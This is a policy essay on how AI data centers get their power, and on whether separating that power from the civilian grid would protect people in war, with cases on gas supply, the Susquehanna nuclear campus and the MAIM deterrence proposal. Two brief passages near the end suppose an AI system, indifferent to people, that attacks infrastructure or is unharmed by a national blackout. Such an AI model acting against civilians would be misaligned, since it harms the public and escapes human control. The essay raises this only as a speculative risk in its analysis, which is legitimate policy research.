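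Even without a grid connection, a campus that kept running in such a crisis could deepen the blackout by burning gas that public power stations could use. Pandey and colleagues note that large combined-cycle plants, which use their waste heat to make more electricity, can be 50 to 80 percent more efficient than simple turbines. The gas that simple turbines burn to power 1 GW of computing could therefore generate 1.5 GW or more at public combined-cycle plants, if those plants were idle for lack of fuel and pipelines could deliver the gas to them.

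Texas has since required gas companies to prepare for cold weather and created a process to protect critical gas facilities from power cuts. The state did much better in its next big test, a storm in January 2026. ERCOT's *Winter Storm Fern* (2026) reports no systemwide outages and no energy emergency. National gas production fell by about 10 billion cubic feet a day during that storm, half as much as in the storms of 2021 and 2022, according to March 2026 testimony by Goggin (2026). Supply was tighter in other regions. Power Magazine reports that for several days all the gas-fired generation in New England relied on liquefied gas. In PJM's region, gas plants delivered 82 percent of their expected capacity at the peak, according to Grid Strategies, a consulting firm.

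### A gas field or a city main

A campus beside a gas field, with its own pipeline from the wells, is far more separable than one on a gas main that serves a city. A failure of the private pipeline would stop the computing without cutting off heat to any home, and the campus would keep running if the city's main failed. Many developers are building near gas fields anyway because the fuel is cheap and close. Thomas cites West Texas, Ohio, and two Pennsylvania projects above the Marcellus Shale, which produces 31 percent of American gas.

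If the campus and the homes share a gas main, they lose pressure together. Losing gas can be worse for a household than losing electricity, because technicians may have to visit every home to turn the supply back on safely. The gas company could protect the homes by cutting off the campus first, much as an electric utility can open the switch at a data center's substation. But it would need the legal right to do so, which a firm contract might deny it.

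The campus in the gas field may be less reliable, though, because it depends on one group of wells, and in 2021 the trouble started at the wells. A city's gas main can often draw on several fields and on underground storage. Most turbines also need processed gas, and the nearest processing plant may serve the wider market and run on grid electricity. Reciprocating engines, which work like very large car engines, tolerate impurities better.

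A campus with a private pipeline is still part of the gas market, since producers could have sold the same gas to someone else. FERC (2025) expected American demand to exceed production in the winter of 2025–26, as in earlier winters, with stored gas filling the gap. A large campus that burns gas all year leaves less to store for winter. This would more likely raise prices than leave homes cold, except in a severe storm.

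In Ireland, on-site gas plants would do little to separate data centers' power supply from that of homes. The country imports most of its gas by pipeline from Great Britain, and many of its public power stations burn gas. Ireland requires new data centers to bring their own generation or batteries, which may add gas plants that depend on the same imports. A long interruption to those imports could stop the gas-fired public stations and the data centers' plants at about the same time.

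The Irish regulator, the CRU, has warned that new data centers and power plants could greatly affect the gas system. It proposed that new industrial customers accept interruptible gas connections until the network has more capacity. Gas generators that take part in the electricity market would be exempt. Under that proposal, a data center that left the grid to run on its own gas plant could lose its fuel in a shortage, while a plant that also supplied the public would keep it.

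### Why gas plants rarely store their fuel

An islanded gas plant can usually run for only minutes or hours after its supply stops, because few sites would pay to store gas while a pipeline delivers it continuously. A 200 MW site needs about 1.2 million liters of diesel to run for a day, enough to fill half an Olympic swimming pool, while the same energy in gas at ordinary pressure would fill nearly 500 pools. Storing the gas compressed requires thick steel tanks, and storing it as a liquid requires keeping it at about −162°C and warming it again before use.

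Dual-fuel plants normally burn gas and switch to oil from a tank when gas runs short. A site can do much the same with separate diesel generators. Bowling Green will have some, according to Marcellus Drilling News' *Will-Power 3rd OH Facebook Gas-Fired Plant Begins Const. Any Time*. Pandey and colleagues describe a planned site with 613 MW of gas engines and 152 MW of diesel generators. The diesel generators could cover for a few broken engines but not for the loss of the pipeline.

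Stored oil makes it harder to stop a campus's computing by cutting off its gas. It can also help civilians, because a campus that switches to oil during a cold spell leaves its gas for homes and public power stations. Both effects last only until the oil runs out.

### When a hybrid site's own plant fails

In normal operation, a grid connection lets a hybrid site run with fewer spare generators and batteries. The grid can keep the frequency stable and supply power during maintenance, and the site can sell surplus power to it. Schneider Electric's *Hyperscale data center design for an on-site, self-generation solution* (2020) describes a four-building design with 67 MW of capacity. To have power 99.999 percent of the time, the design needed three spare gas engines without a grid connection, but only two if the grid backed up one of the buildings.

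The connection also exposes the grid to the site's power swings, so some utilities limit those swings. Southern Company, whose territory includes Atlanta, allows large customers to change their demand by no more than 20 MW a minute, averaged over ten minutes, according to Ghosh and colleagues.

A worse case for the grid is the sudden failure of the site's own plant. Its load on the grid then rises by

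ΔP = min(L, W) − (L − G)

where L is the site's total demand, G is what its plant was generating, and W is its withdrawal limit. Take a 1,000 MW campus that generates 800 MW itself and normally draws 200. If its connection allows the full 1,000 MW, the grid has to find another 800 MW at once. In Texas, a jump of that size would lower the frequency by about 0.12 Hz. If the limit is 300 MW, the extra load is only 100 MW.

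Large grids can usually absorb an 800 MW jump in demand, but a load pocket may not have enough lines to bring in the extra power. If the utility builds enough lines to carry the campus's full demand, the on-site plant does little to reduce the campus's dependence on shared equipment.

The bigger concern is that the plant may fail for the same reason the grid is struggling. In a repeat of February 2021, a hybrid campus could lose its gas and need hundreds of megawatts from the grid just as the grid operator was cutting off homes. Texas's withdrawal limits and its power to cut off large customers address this risk. Batteries also help, because two hours of stored energy give the operator time to decide whether the campus can have more power and staff time to shut down the computers in an orderly way.

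### Competing for the same equipment

Data centers that build their own plants compete with utilities for much of the equipment that utilities need for growth and repairs. The competition is strongest for large gas turbines. In February, Latitude Media reported estimates from the investment bank Jefferies that buyers had reserved more than 90 percent of the large turbines due in 2028, compared with about 65 percent of the smaller systems that data centers tend to use on site.

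The smaller machines don't fully avoid the bottleneck. According to Pandey and colleagues, the four Western companies that make most gas turbine blades and vanes also supply jet engine makers. Many data centers have relied on rented turbines, but *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (2026) warns that continued growth will eventually exhaust the rental supply. Jefferies, however, expects annual production of turbines and close substitutes to grow by more than 80 percent by 2030, to over 125 GW, and warns that high-voltage equipment could run short instead.

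In a war, high-voltage equipment matters more to civilians, because a utility can't restore a damaged substation without it. Ghosh and colleagues put the wait for a main substation transformer at 36 to 52 months, compared with 18 to 24 for an on-site turbine and 9 to 15 for a battery system. An islanded campus can start without one, because its generators can feed the buildings at 13,200 volts. But an owner that plans to connect to the grid later will probably order a transformer early and join the same queue as the utilities.

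After an attack, a utility might need transformers that data center companies had already bought. The companies can also afford to pay far more than the utility, because delays cost them so much. A government could redirect the equipment, but only if the voltages and designs matched, which they often don't.

Mobile generators would be easier to redirect. Thomas describes a trailer-mounted 35 MW turbine that GE Vernova, its maker, says it can install in 14 days. xAI has used dozens of them at Colossus. By JLARC's rule of thumb, one turbine could power a Virginia town of 35,000 people if the town had gas or another suitable fuel and its local lines were intact.

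## What changes if the dedicated plant is nuclear?

A reactor usually runs for 18 to 24 months on one load of fuel. A data center with its own reactor would therefore avoid the gas plant's main weakness, the pipeline it shares with homes. But most of the world's reactors rely on the grid for safety, which ties them to the public supply more closely than gas turbines are. An attack on a reactor could also release radioactivity.

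AI companies can get nuclear power in three ways. Only a new small reactor could plausibly run without a grid connection.

| Arrangement | Status in late 2026 | Can it run without the grid? |
|---|---|---|
| Contract for nuclear power delivered over the grid | In use, with large new deals in the autumn | No |
| Data center beside an existing reactor | Operated at Susquehanna, Pennsylvania, where the owner planned to switch to grid delivery in spring 2026 | Not with a conventional reactor |
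| New small reactor built for one site | Plans only, as far as is known | Possibly |

### Buying nuclear power over the grid

Under a supply contract, a technology company pays a nuclear plant's owner for a set amount of electricity. The plant feeds the public grid, and the data center draws from the grid like any other customer. Constellation, the largest nuclear operator in the United States, signed two such 20-year contracts within about a week in autumn 2026.

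Constellation (2026) announced that the first deal, with Amazon, would add 190 MW at the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland. The deal will also extend the plant's operating life (World Nuclear News, *Constellation, Amazon agree nuclear-focused power purchase deal*, 2026). The second, with Google, supports 890 MW of extra output at 11 reactors in PJM's region (Patel, *Google Deal Backs 890 MW of Constellation Nuclear Uprates*, 2026). Together, the deals total almost 1.1 GW (Walton, *Constellation, Google strike 890-MW nuclear deal in PJM*, 2026).

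These contracts do not make a data center's power supply more separable from the civilian grid, because they change who pays for the electricity but not how it reaches the data center. If Calvert Cliffs shut down, Amazon's data centers would keep running on power from other plants. A reactor under contract to a data center could not supply it if the lines to the data center failed.

### Amazon's campus at Susquehanna

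The Susquehanna plant has two reactors of 1,260 MW each. Its owner, Talen Energy, developed a data center campus next door and agreed in March 2024 to power Amazon's operations there, according to the company's *Powering Data*. In the first design, the campus connected to the plant on the plant's side of the grid connection. An agreement that took effect in 2023 allowed up to 150 MW of data center load behind each reactor. It also required equipment that would disconnect the load if its reactor stopped, so that the data center could not draw on the grid.

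In November 2023 one reactor stopped unexpectedly, and the data center drew power from the grid for several hours when it should have used the other reactor. Talen's subsidiary later told regulators that it had paid for the power and installed more protective equipment, according to FERC's *Order Rejecting Amendments to Interconnection Service Agreement* (2024).

A larger campus would make such a failure worse. Suppose one reactor sends 480 MW to the campus and its remaining 780 MW to the grid. If the reactor stops, the grid has to replace 780 MW if the campus disconnects, or the full 1,260 MW if it stays connected.

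In June 2024 PJM asked FERC to approve an increase in the campus's supply from 300 to 480 MW, the most it thought the plant could divert without grid upgrades. Talen planned to supply up to 960 MW. Two large utility companies, Exelon and AEP, objected that the campus would benefit from the grid without paying for it, and that this could shift up to $140 million a year in costs onto other customers. Talen's side replied that $140 million was only what the local utility would have earned by serving the campus itself.

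Exelon and AEP also argued that a nuclear plant cannot run without outside electricity. They added that reactors do not normally adjust output to follow demand, so other plants on the grid would have to balance changes in the campus's power use. PJM's independent market monitor called the idea of fully isolating the campus an "illusion". Constellation, which supported the plan, replied that automatic switches could keep the campus from drawing grid power, and that any grid services went to the reactor, not the data center. That may be a fair argument about who should pay, but a data center that relies on the reactor still depends on the grid if the reactor does.

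FERC rejected the expansion by two votes to one in November 2024, on narrow grounds. PJM had to show that the site's unusual features made the agreement's non-standard terms necessary, but many of those terms came from PJM's general guidance for such sites. FERC did not settle the larger questions about reliability and cost. Its chairman, Willie Phillips, dissented, calling the decision a setback for reliability and for American leadership in AI. The existing 300 MW arrangement stayed in force.

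The plant's owner took FERC to a federal appeals court, in a case FERC lists as *Susquehanna Nuclear LLC v. FERC*. In June 2025, Talen and Amazon agreed on a different arrangement. Power Magazine reports that the plant would send its output to the grid, and the local utility, PPL, would deliver electricity to Amazon. The contract covers up to 1,920 MW through 2042, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Talen and Amazon expand their partnership for Pennsylvania*. This maximum is about three-quarters of the plant's capacity. Some of the electricity may go to Amazon sites elsewhere in the state.

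Talen scheduled the changeover for spring 2026. Once it is complete, the best-known data center with its own reactor will get its power as a grid customer, even though it is next to a nuclear plant.

### Why a conventional reactor needs the grid

A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down, because the radioactive material in its fuel continues to decay. A common approximation for this decay heat is

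P/P₀ ≈ 0.062 × [t^(−0.2) − (t + T)^(−0.2)]

where P₀ is the reactor's heat output before shutdown, P is its heat output t seconds afterward, and T is how many seconds it had been running. After a year of operation, decay heat is about 6 percent of full power one second after shutdown, 1 percent after an hour and 0.4 percent after a day. A reactor the size of Susquehanna's produces nearly 4,000 MW of heat to make 1,260 MW of electricity, so a day after shutdown its cooling system still has to remove about 17 MW.

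Most conventional reactors use electric pumps to remove this heat. A reactor that has shut down generates no electricity, so the power for its pumps has to come from somewhere else. General Design Criterion 17 of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) therefore requires plants to have both an on-site and an off-site power supply. The off-site supply must come from the transmission network through two physically independent circuits. Diesel generators are the usual on-site reserve, and American plants typically keep about a week's fuel for them.

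In 2011, an earthquake cut off-site power to the Fukushima plant, the tsunami that followed disabled most of its diesel generators, and three reactor cores melted.

A nuclear plant can lose grid power repeatedly in a war. By September 2025 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had counted ten complete losses of off-site power at Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia plant, which Russian forces have occupied since March 2022. The tenth lasted about a month, and diesel generators ran the cooling pumps throughout. All six reactors had been shut down for more than a year by then, so they were producing little heat. A plant running at full power when the lines failed would have had a much smaller safety margin. In the Gulf, a reactor at Barakah also relied on its diesel generators after the drone strike in May 2026.

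Exelon and AEP's claim that a nuclear plant cannot operate separately from the grid is slightly too strong. For several days in September 2022, one Zaporizhzhia reactor ran at low power with no working line to the grid and supplied the plant's own equipment. This was an emergency measure, and operators shut the reactor down once a line was available again. It is a poor model for powering an AI campus whose demand can change by a third in a fraction of a second.

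### Rules for data centers beside power plants

In December 2025 FERC ordered PJM to write clear rules for co-located loads, meaning customers that connect on a power plant's side of its grid connection. Under FERC's *Order on Show Cause Proceeding, Directing Compliance Filings, Establishing Paper Hearing* (2025), such a site is by definition connected to the grid and runs in step with it. A summary by FERC lists the four types of service that the site's electricity supplier can choose from:

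1. Ordinary network service, for sites that want to rely on the grid as fully as other customers do.
2. Interim non-firm service, until the upgrades needed for ordinary service are ready.
3. Firm service up to an agreed level of demand.
4. Non-firm service up to an agreed level of demand.

Under all four, the site has to help pay for frequency control and black-start services based on its total demand, including the part the neighboring plant supplies. On this point, FERC largely accepted Exelon and AEP's argument about Susquehanna.

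The order also protects existing customers. A power plant that already serves the grid cannot withdraw capacity for a data center until any transmission upgrades those customers need are in service. But those upgrades are lines and substations, which don't replace the electricity the plant used to supply.

NOVEC, an electric cooperative in Northern Virginia, told FERC that it would be unfair to dedicate an old nuclear plant to one customer after the public had paid for it and borne the risk of building it. Constellation answered that customers had paid for electricity service, not for a share of the plant.

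The rules could affect many sites, since FERC found that such arrangements were becoming more common in PJM's region. In June 2026, FERC ordered six grid operators to justify or revise how they connect large customers. Howland (2026) reports in *6 takeaways from FERC’s data center interconnection decision* that Commissioner David LaCerte said the agency would dictate solutions if the operators failed to act. According to Howland, PJM proposed in its November response to study new large customers and new power plants together in a one-year review. That might make it easier to spot a campus that would take more power than new plants were adding.

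### Who goes without the gigawatt?

Suppose a region has 10,000 MW of dependable supply and a peak demand of 9,000 MW. It can lose a 1,000 MW plant at the peak and still serve everyone. If a new data center reserves the whole output of an existing 1,000 MW reactor, the other customers have 9,000 MW of supply for 9,000 MW of demand. Until someone built a replacement, any plant failure at the peak would cause blackouts. By JLARC's rule of thumb, 1,000 MW is enough for Virginia towns with a combined population of a million.

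Experts for Talen's side told FERC that a new data center affects the electricity market the same way whether it is next to a reactor or elsewhere on the grid. They are right about the total, since 1,000 MW of new demand reduces the region's reserve by the same amount either way. But FERC noted that co-located sites can add demand unusually fast, which leaves less time to build new supply.

It also matters who has first claim on the reactor's power in a shortage. If the data center is an ordinary grid customer, its utility may be able to cut it off and leave more of that power for homes. A plant that has formally withdrawn capacity from PJM's market no longer has to provide that capacity to the grid, so homes could lose power while the reactor kept supplying the data center. Susquehanna's new design is probably better for civilians in this respect, although it makes the campus less separate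 from the grid.

Constellation's recent contracts mostly avoid reducing the power available to other customers because they pay for added output. If data centers took only the additional 1,080 MW, other customers would have as much power as before. Susquehanna's contract is mainly for existing output, and at the full 1,920 MW it would leave about 600 MW of the plant's capacity for everyone else.

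If an attack destroyed the data center but spared the reactor and its lines, the reactor's power could go to other customers. Suddenly losing the demand of a 1,000 MW campus would raise the eastern grid's frequency by only about 0.03 Hz.

### If someone attacks a site beside a reactor

In June 2025, during an earlier round of fighting between Israel and Iran, IAEA director general Rafael Grossi told the UN Security Council that a direct hit on Iran's Bushehr nuclear power plant could release a very large amount of radioactivity. He said that losing the plant's outside power could also lead to a core melt and a large release. In the worst case, people up to several hundred kilometers away might have to evacuate, shelter or take iodine tablets, and governments might have to restrict food.

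An attack on a neighboring data center would be much less likely to cause such a release, because debris from a data hall would probably not breach a reactor's thick containment building. But the plant could lose its outside power and would then depend on its backup diesel generators. Even if the plant was undamaged, operators might shut both reactors as a precaution. At Susquehanna that would remove up to 2,520 MW of supply from the grid, so an attack on the data center alone could cause a shortage for households.

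The first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions gives nuclear power plants special protection. It also restricts attacks on military targets near a plant if they could cause a radioactive release that severely harms civilians. The plant can lose its protection if its electricity gives regular, significant and direct support to military operations and an attack is the only feasible way to end that support. A reactor that powers military AI could raise the question of whether this exception applies. Neither the United States nor Iran has ratified the protocol.

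The danger of hitting the reactor might deter a rival from striking a campus beside it. But that protection would come from putting people living near the plant at risk, which is the opposite of what separability is meant to achieve.

### Would small reactors be different?

Small modular reactors, which generate up to about 300 MW each, could remove the strongest reason for a grid connection. The American company NuScale designed a 77 MW reactor that sits in a pool of water and cools itself by natural circulation after a shutdown. The NRC accepted that the design doesn't need safety-grade electrical power and exempted it from the usual off-site power requirement.

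A reactor's cooling method matters more than its size. Westinghouse's AP1000, a conventional-sized reactor of about 1,100 MW, can cool itself for three days without pumps or diesel generators.

Like an islanded gas site, an islanded nuclear site would need batteries, a way to start without the grid, and spare units to run while a reactor is shut down for refueling. If an attack destroyed the data hall, the reactors would have nothing else to power and would immediately have to cut their output or shut down.

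No AI campus is known to run on a small reactor yet. The four on-site plants that Cleanview found operating in mid-2026 all burn gas. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, once forecast that existing nuclear plants could supply some AI sites in the near term and small on-site reactors could follow within a few years. Troutman Pepper Locke's *Why AI Data Centres Are Turning to Off-Grid Gas Solutions* (2026) concludes that small reactors "have yet to reach commercial deployment at scale". Russia and China operate a few. Amazon and Talen have agreed only to explore building small reactors in Pennsylvania.

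A 77 MW small reactor would hold roughly 6 percent as much radioactive material as one of Susquehanna's large reactors. But a 1,000 MW campus would need at least 13 small reactors, which together would hold about as much as one large reactor. Damage to one unit might release only a fraction of the total, though units that share a building and a cooling pool could fail together.

Since 2023 the NRC has allowed small reactors to have emergency planning zones that end at the site boundary, if the operator shows that radiation doses beyond it would stay low enough. Large American plants normally plan for a radius of about 10 miles. The NRC doesn't require companies to design reactors to withstand an attack by a foreign enemy, so a small emergency zone is weak evidence of how far radioactivity would spread after a military strike.

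## Would separating the supplies reduce harm to civilians?

A reactor beside a data center could deter an attack only by putting its neighbors at risk. The proposal that introduced MAIM instead recommends keeping AI data centers away from people. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, published it in 2025. They expect states to sabotage a rival's AI project before it gives the rival a decisive advantage, and think this threat should make every state more cautious. Their escalation ladder of increasingly severe measures runs from spying and covert sabotage to physical attacks on data centers "or corresponding power plants".

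Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang advise building large AI data centers in remote areas, by analogy with "city avoidance" in nuclear strategy. Distance would protect a city from explosions and debris, but not necessarily from a blackout, because a remote campus can draw on the same power stations as a city hundreds of kilometers away. The "corresponding power plants" of a campus on the public grid also supply homes, while an islanded campus has its own plant. City avoidance therefore protects a city's electricity only if the campus also has a separate supply.

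The nuclear version of the idea was about which targets to attack, not where to build them. In *The No-Cities Doctrine*, a speech to graduates of the University of Michigan, US defense secretary Robert McNamara (1962) said that in a nuclear war the United States should aim to destroy the enemy's military forces and spare its civilians. He hoped this would give the enemy a strong reason to spare American cities too. A government can abandon such a policy overnight, but a data center stays in place for decades. A closer parallel may be the missile silos that the United States built on the thinly populated Great Plains, which put likely targets far from most Americans but close to local farmers.

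### One campus, four ways to power it

A hypothetical 1,000 MW campus in the area of the eastern US grid could be hybrid or islanded. The hybrid site would generate 800 MW itself, draw 200 MW from the grid, and could never draw more than 300 MW from it. The islanded site would have its own gas pipeline.

| Kind of site | Data hall destroyed | Dedicated supply disabled | Shared grid equipment disabled |
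|---|---|---|---|
| Grid-tied with backup | Homes keep power if the grid can absorb a 1,000 MW drop. Computing stops for months. | Homes as for the data hall. Computing continues for a day or two, or longer with fuel deliveries. | Homes may lose power for hours or days. Computing continues while fuel lasts. |
| Grid-tied without backup | Homes keep power if the grid can absorb a 1,000 MW drop. Computing stops for months. | Homes as for the data hall. Computing stops until repairs are complete. | Homes may lose power for hours or days. Computing may stop with them. |
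| Hybrid | Homes keep power if the grid can absorb a 200 MW drop. Computing stops for months. | Homes very likely keep power. About 300 MW of computing can continue if only the plant fails, 800 MW if only the grid connection fails, and none if both fail. | Homes may lose power for hours or days. About 800 MW of computing continues. |
| Islanded | Nobody else loses power. Computing stops for months. | Nobody else loses power. Computing stops until repairs are complete. | Homes may lose power for hours or days. Computing continues. |

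In every row, destroying the data hall stops the computing, and homes on a grid this large would very likely keep their power. A separate supply therefore adds little protection in the eastern United States against a single strike that damages nothing outside the fence. It would add much more in Ireland, where a 1,000 MW drop would be larger than the average demand of all the country's data centers.

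The main benefit of separation is that it can change which target an attacker chooses, and that depends on what the attacker wants.

### An attacker that wants to spare civilians

A state that wants to stop a rival's computing without harming the population can already attack the data hall at most large sites. If a site is islanded, the state could instead disable the site's own power plant, which would stop the computing without taking electricity from anyone else. The chips would survive, so a deal in which the owner agreed not to restart them might still be possible. The attack would still endanger the plant's staff.

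Separate supplies protect civilians only if the attacker knows how the site gets its power. Meta's Bowling Green project shows that outsiders can find it hard to tell whether a gas plant serves only one campus or also the public. Even a careful attacker could black out a town if misinformed. The MAIM proposal also calls for more transparency about data centers, which could prevent such mistakes, but companies and governments may be reluctant to publish details that would help a less careful attacker.

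### An attacker that takes the cheapest route

Other attackers may care only about stopping the data center's computing. A state with few long-range weapons, a small group of saboteurs or an AI system indifferent to people might choose the easiest method. If that method is to disable equipment that also supplies a city, the attacker will black out the city as a side effect.

Separation probably protects the most people when an attacker wants to stop the computing and is indifferent to civilians. Once the campus has its own supply, blacking out the city no longer stops the computing, so such an attacker has no reason to do it.

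Backup generators provide some of the same protection, since a blackout stops the computing only if it outlasts the fuel. The civilians most exposed to an attacker indifferent to harming them are therefore those who share a grid with a campus that has no backup, such as Microsoft's near Atlanta. At about $1 million a megawatt, generators for its 636 MW of computing equipment would cost roughly $640 million, less than 3 percent of Epoch AI's estimate of the campus's total cost. They might protect the neighbors almost as well as islanding the campus would, but Microsoft has no commercial reason to pay for them.

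Attackers can also misjudge what an attack will achieve. The arsonists in Berlin who cited AI's energy use cut power to tens of thousands of homes, with no known effect on AI. Separate supplies would deter such attackers only if they knew the supplies were separate and cared whether the attack would affect AI.

Separation could increase the risk to civilians if the attacker is an AI system that depends on the data centers. An AI that runs on the public grid has some reason to keep that grid working. If it ran entirely on islanded sites, a national blackout would harm it much less. This is speculative, and for now such a system would still need people to deliver spare parts and maintain its turbines. But the possibility is a reason to be wary of making AI computing fully independent of the infrastructure that civilians use.

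### An attacker that wants to hurt civilians

Separating the supplies does almost nothing against an attacker that wants people to lose power, because it can attack the grid directly.

States also attack electricity systems for military reasons unrelated to data centers. Lieber Institute's *Dual-Use Objects and Dual-Purpose Attacks* describes a long American record of large attacks on energy infrastructure, including in the Gulf War, Kosovo, the invasion of Iraq and the campaigns against ISIS. Hathaway, Khan and Revkin note that most histories of attacks on "dual-use" objects, which serve both soldiers and civilians, begin with the 1991 strikes on Iraq's electrical system and bridges. They combine a dataset of American airstrikes in Iraq and Syria from 2014 to 2018 with reporting from the places hit, and conclude that the US military has struck many kinds of dual-use objects, causing great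 harm to civilians.

Separate supplies could at least remove one justification for attacking the public grid. Under the laws of war, an object becomes a lawful target if it makes an effective contribution to military action and if destroying it offers a definite military advantage. A public power station that powers a military AI system might meet that test. According to a primer from Just Security, an online law journal, some links to the military are too remote to make a facility a target, but a facility is not immune just because it serves civilians. If the AI system had its own plant, an attacker could not cite the system as a reason to hit the public one. Public grids also supply arms factories and bases, though, so the attacker could often find another reason.

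After such an attack, an islanded site would be less useful to civilians than a hybrid one because it has no line to the grid. A hybrid site could stop computing and send its electricity to nearby homes if the lines still worked.

### Could cleaner targets invite more strikes?

Separating the supplies could make attacks on data centers more likely, because a leader who would never black out a city might be willing to bomb an isolated campus. McNamara's speech met a similar objection. According to the introduction to a reprint of *McNamara’s “No Cities” Speech*, the public feared that a doctrine of limited war would make the use of nuclear weapons more likely. He soon played the idea down and adopted "assured destruction" instead.

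The law could have the same effect. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* explains that an attacker must weigh foreseeable civilian deaths, injuries and physical damage, including indirect harm, against the military gain. Deaths in a hospital that lost electricity would presumably count. Separating the supplies would make such deaths less likely, so a strike on a data center doing military work would more easily pass this test.

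A simple formula shows when this objection succeeds. The expected harm to civilians is

H = p × (d + e)

where p is the chance of a strike, d is the harm from lost electricity if a strike happens, and e is all the other harm, including retaliation and a wider war. Suppose separation cuts d from 100 units to 20. If e is zero, the chance of a strike would have to rise more than fivefold before civilians were worse off. If e is 1,000, the total falls only from 1,100 to 1,020, and an 8 percent rise in the chance of a strike is enough to cancel the benefit.

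Separation is therefore easier to defend in a war that has already started, where one more strike may not add much to the danger of escalation. It is harder to defend in peacetime deterrence between nuclear powers, because a strike on the other side's territory could start a war that kills far more people than any blackout. Supporters of MAIM could reply that separation also reduces e, since a government may retaliate less severely if a strike kills few people and doesn't cut off civilian power. This is plausible but untested. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) leaves open how escalatory an attack on AI infrastructure would be, and notes that nobody knows where states would draw their red lines.

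In the war with Iran, the March 1 strikes on Amazon's data centers drew retaliation even though they apparently left nearby homes with electricity. According to Lawfare, American and Israeli forces reportedly responded by bombing at least two data centers in Tehran on March 5, and Iranian news agencies then published a list of dozens of other facilities as suitable targets. About a month after the first strikes, another attack damaged an Oracle data center in Dubai, according to an article by Jason Vogt and Nina Kollars for the Modern War Institute at West Point. All these countries were already under attack or at war, so the episode offers a little evidence of how quickly such strikes can become reciprocal, but not of whether they could start a war.

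A strike could also draw new countries into a conflict. *Clouds of war*, from UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, warns that a conflict could widen because armed forces may run their computing in neutral states. Moving a campus to a remote part of a neutral country would not reduce that danger.

Deterrence may also not last as long as the data centers. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) calls the risk of escalation a substantive downside of MAIM, but adds that this risk also rises in an unrestrained race, so abandoning deterrence would not remove it. The paper expects any such regime to be temporary, because better chips and algorithms will keep making powerful AI easier to build. If a company builds a campus in the desert today because of this policy, the campus could long outlast it, and the separate supply would then be useful mainly against indifferent attackers and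 accidents.

### Losing the peaceful off switch

A utility can lawfully disconnect a data center from the grid, but building the data center off the grid would remove that option. Losing the option matters less if the site has working backup power, because disconnection wouldn't immediately stop its computing.

Islanding removes an effective off switch only at grid-tied sites without backup power. A government could replace that switch by requiring, as a condition of the site's permits, a gas shutoff valve under official control. The valve would need protection, since anyone else who gained control of it could also stop the computing.

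An off-grid, gas-powered data center campus might be easier to monitor under an international agreement. If all its energy came through one pipeline, inspectors could tell from a single meter whether it was running at full power, provided they also checked for stored fuel and other energy sources. The meter couldn't show whether the chips were training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions.

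### Neighbors, water and fuel

A data center with its own power supply can still be near people. Vogt and Kollars report that 67 percent of new American data centers are planned for rural areas and the other third elsewhere. xAI's Colossus, an early example of a large AI site with its own gas turbines, is close to homes in Memphis.

On-site generation can make a data center near homes more dangerous. A grid-tied data center may get its power from a station many miles away, whereas an islanded one has a power plant, a gas supply and often fuel tanks on the same site. If an attacker hits the plant, the fire will be next to those homes. These sites can also harm people in peacetime. AI Now Institute's *The Problem of Data Centers* links their noise to headaches, stress and disrupted sleep among workers and nearby residents.

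Regulators could require a minimum distance between homes and any large data center with its own power plant, though companies want fuel, fiber-optic cable and workers nearby.

Remote sites may also share water with nearby towns. The AI Now Institute reports that a single data center can use as much water as a city of 50,000 people, although designs that recirculate their cooling water need far less. If a data center and a small town depend on the same pumping station, an attack on it could shut down the data center and cut off the town's water. A drought could also leave the two competing for water.

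Even a remote data center can share a fuel supply with distant cities, unless it has its own pipeline. Vogt and Kollars describe a proposed 40,000-acre campus in rural Utah with its own gas pipeline and a 9 GW power station. Such a campus would share little equipment with any city but would concentrate an enormous amount of computing at one site.

### When people depend on the computing

Separate electricity supplies can't protect civilians from losing the services that data centers run. On October 20, 2025, a fault at Amazon Web Services in Northern Virginia disrupted banking, logistics and government work even though civilians still had electricity. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Data Centers at Risk* (2025) counts more than 6.5 million website outages. The Gulf strikes caused similar disruption during a war, and some customers never recovered their data.

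The laws of war may give little weight to the harm civilians suffer when they lose data-center services. According to Just Security's analysis of the Gulf strikes, inconvenience doesn't count when an attacker weighs civilian harm. Losing access to a bank account would count only if it led to physical consequences such as severe hunger. But if a data center runs critical medical services, the attacker has to consider the harm to patients' health.

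Lawyers also disagree about the civilian computers inside a building that does military work. The United States and Israel consider the whole building a military target and hold that the attacker can disregard the civilian servers in it. The International Committee of the Red Cross holds that the attacker must still take damage to those servers into account. The difference could matter a great deal at a cloud data center where an army uses some of the servers and a hospital uses others.

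Separating military from civilian computing would protect civilians more than separating their power supplies. The laws of war already require governments to take feasible precautions to protect their own civilians from attacks. Just Security suggests that armed forces use their own data centers or, failing that, keep their data away from buildings that hold health or banking records. It cites South Korea, which built a data center only for defense. When North Korea attacked it in 2017, civilian data and services were not affected.

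Outsiders often can't easily tell military computing from civilian computing. The Intercept (2026) quotes the lawyer León Castellanos-Jankiewicz, who says the legality of a strike depends on whether the particular facility is serving military operations at that moment. A campus full of AI chips could train a model one month and answer questions for hospitals and an army the next, with no visible change to its power lines.

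*When the Cloud Becomes a Target* (Amoah, Bazilian and Matisek, 2026) recommends spreading data centers over a wider area and treating them as critical infrastructure. This could conflict with building a few remote AI campuses. A bank with copies of its systems in several places is more likely to survive a strike, but smaller data centers are more likely to share substations with homes. It may be best to spread everyday services over many sites and concentrate AI training in remote places with their own power. Companies would need a reason to separate the two, since using the same chips for both is often cheaper.

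### Several dozen strikes

A single strike is unlikely to stop a major power's AI development. According to a 2026 quantitative model, a serious attempt to delay it would involve at least several dozen targets, including data centers and the factories that supply their chips. Even then, the delay would probably be about one to five years. In the model, no attack in the last year before superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) delayed it by more than three years.

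The delay is short mainly because new chips keep arriving. Suppose a country's AI computing capacity triples every year and an attack destroys 90 percent of it. This initially sets the country back about two years. But if its chip supply and construction continue, it adds twice its pre-attack capacity over the next year. It then has 2.1 times its pre-attack capacity instead of three times, which puts it about four months behind. After another year, the gap is about five weeks.

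The country could also recover by moving its surviving chips from ordinary customers to its leading AI project. In the model, this could cancel much of the delay, and after lighter attacks the project could end up with more computing than before. Algorithms would keep improving in the meantime, so each new system would need less computing.

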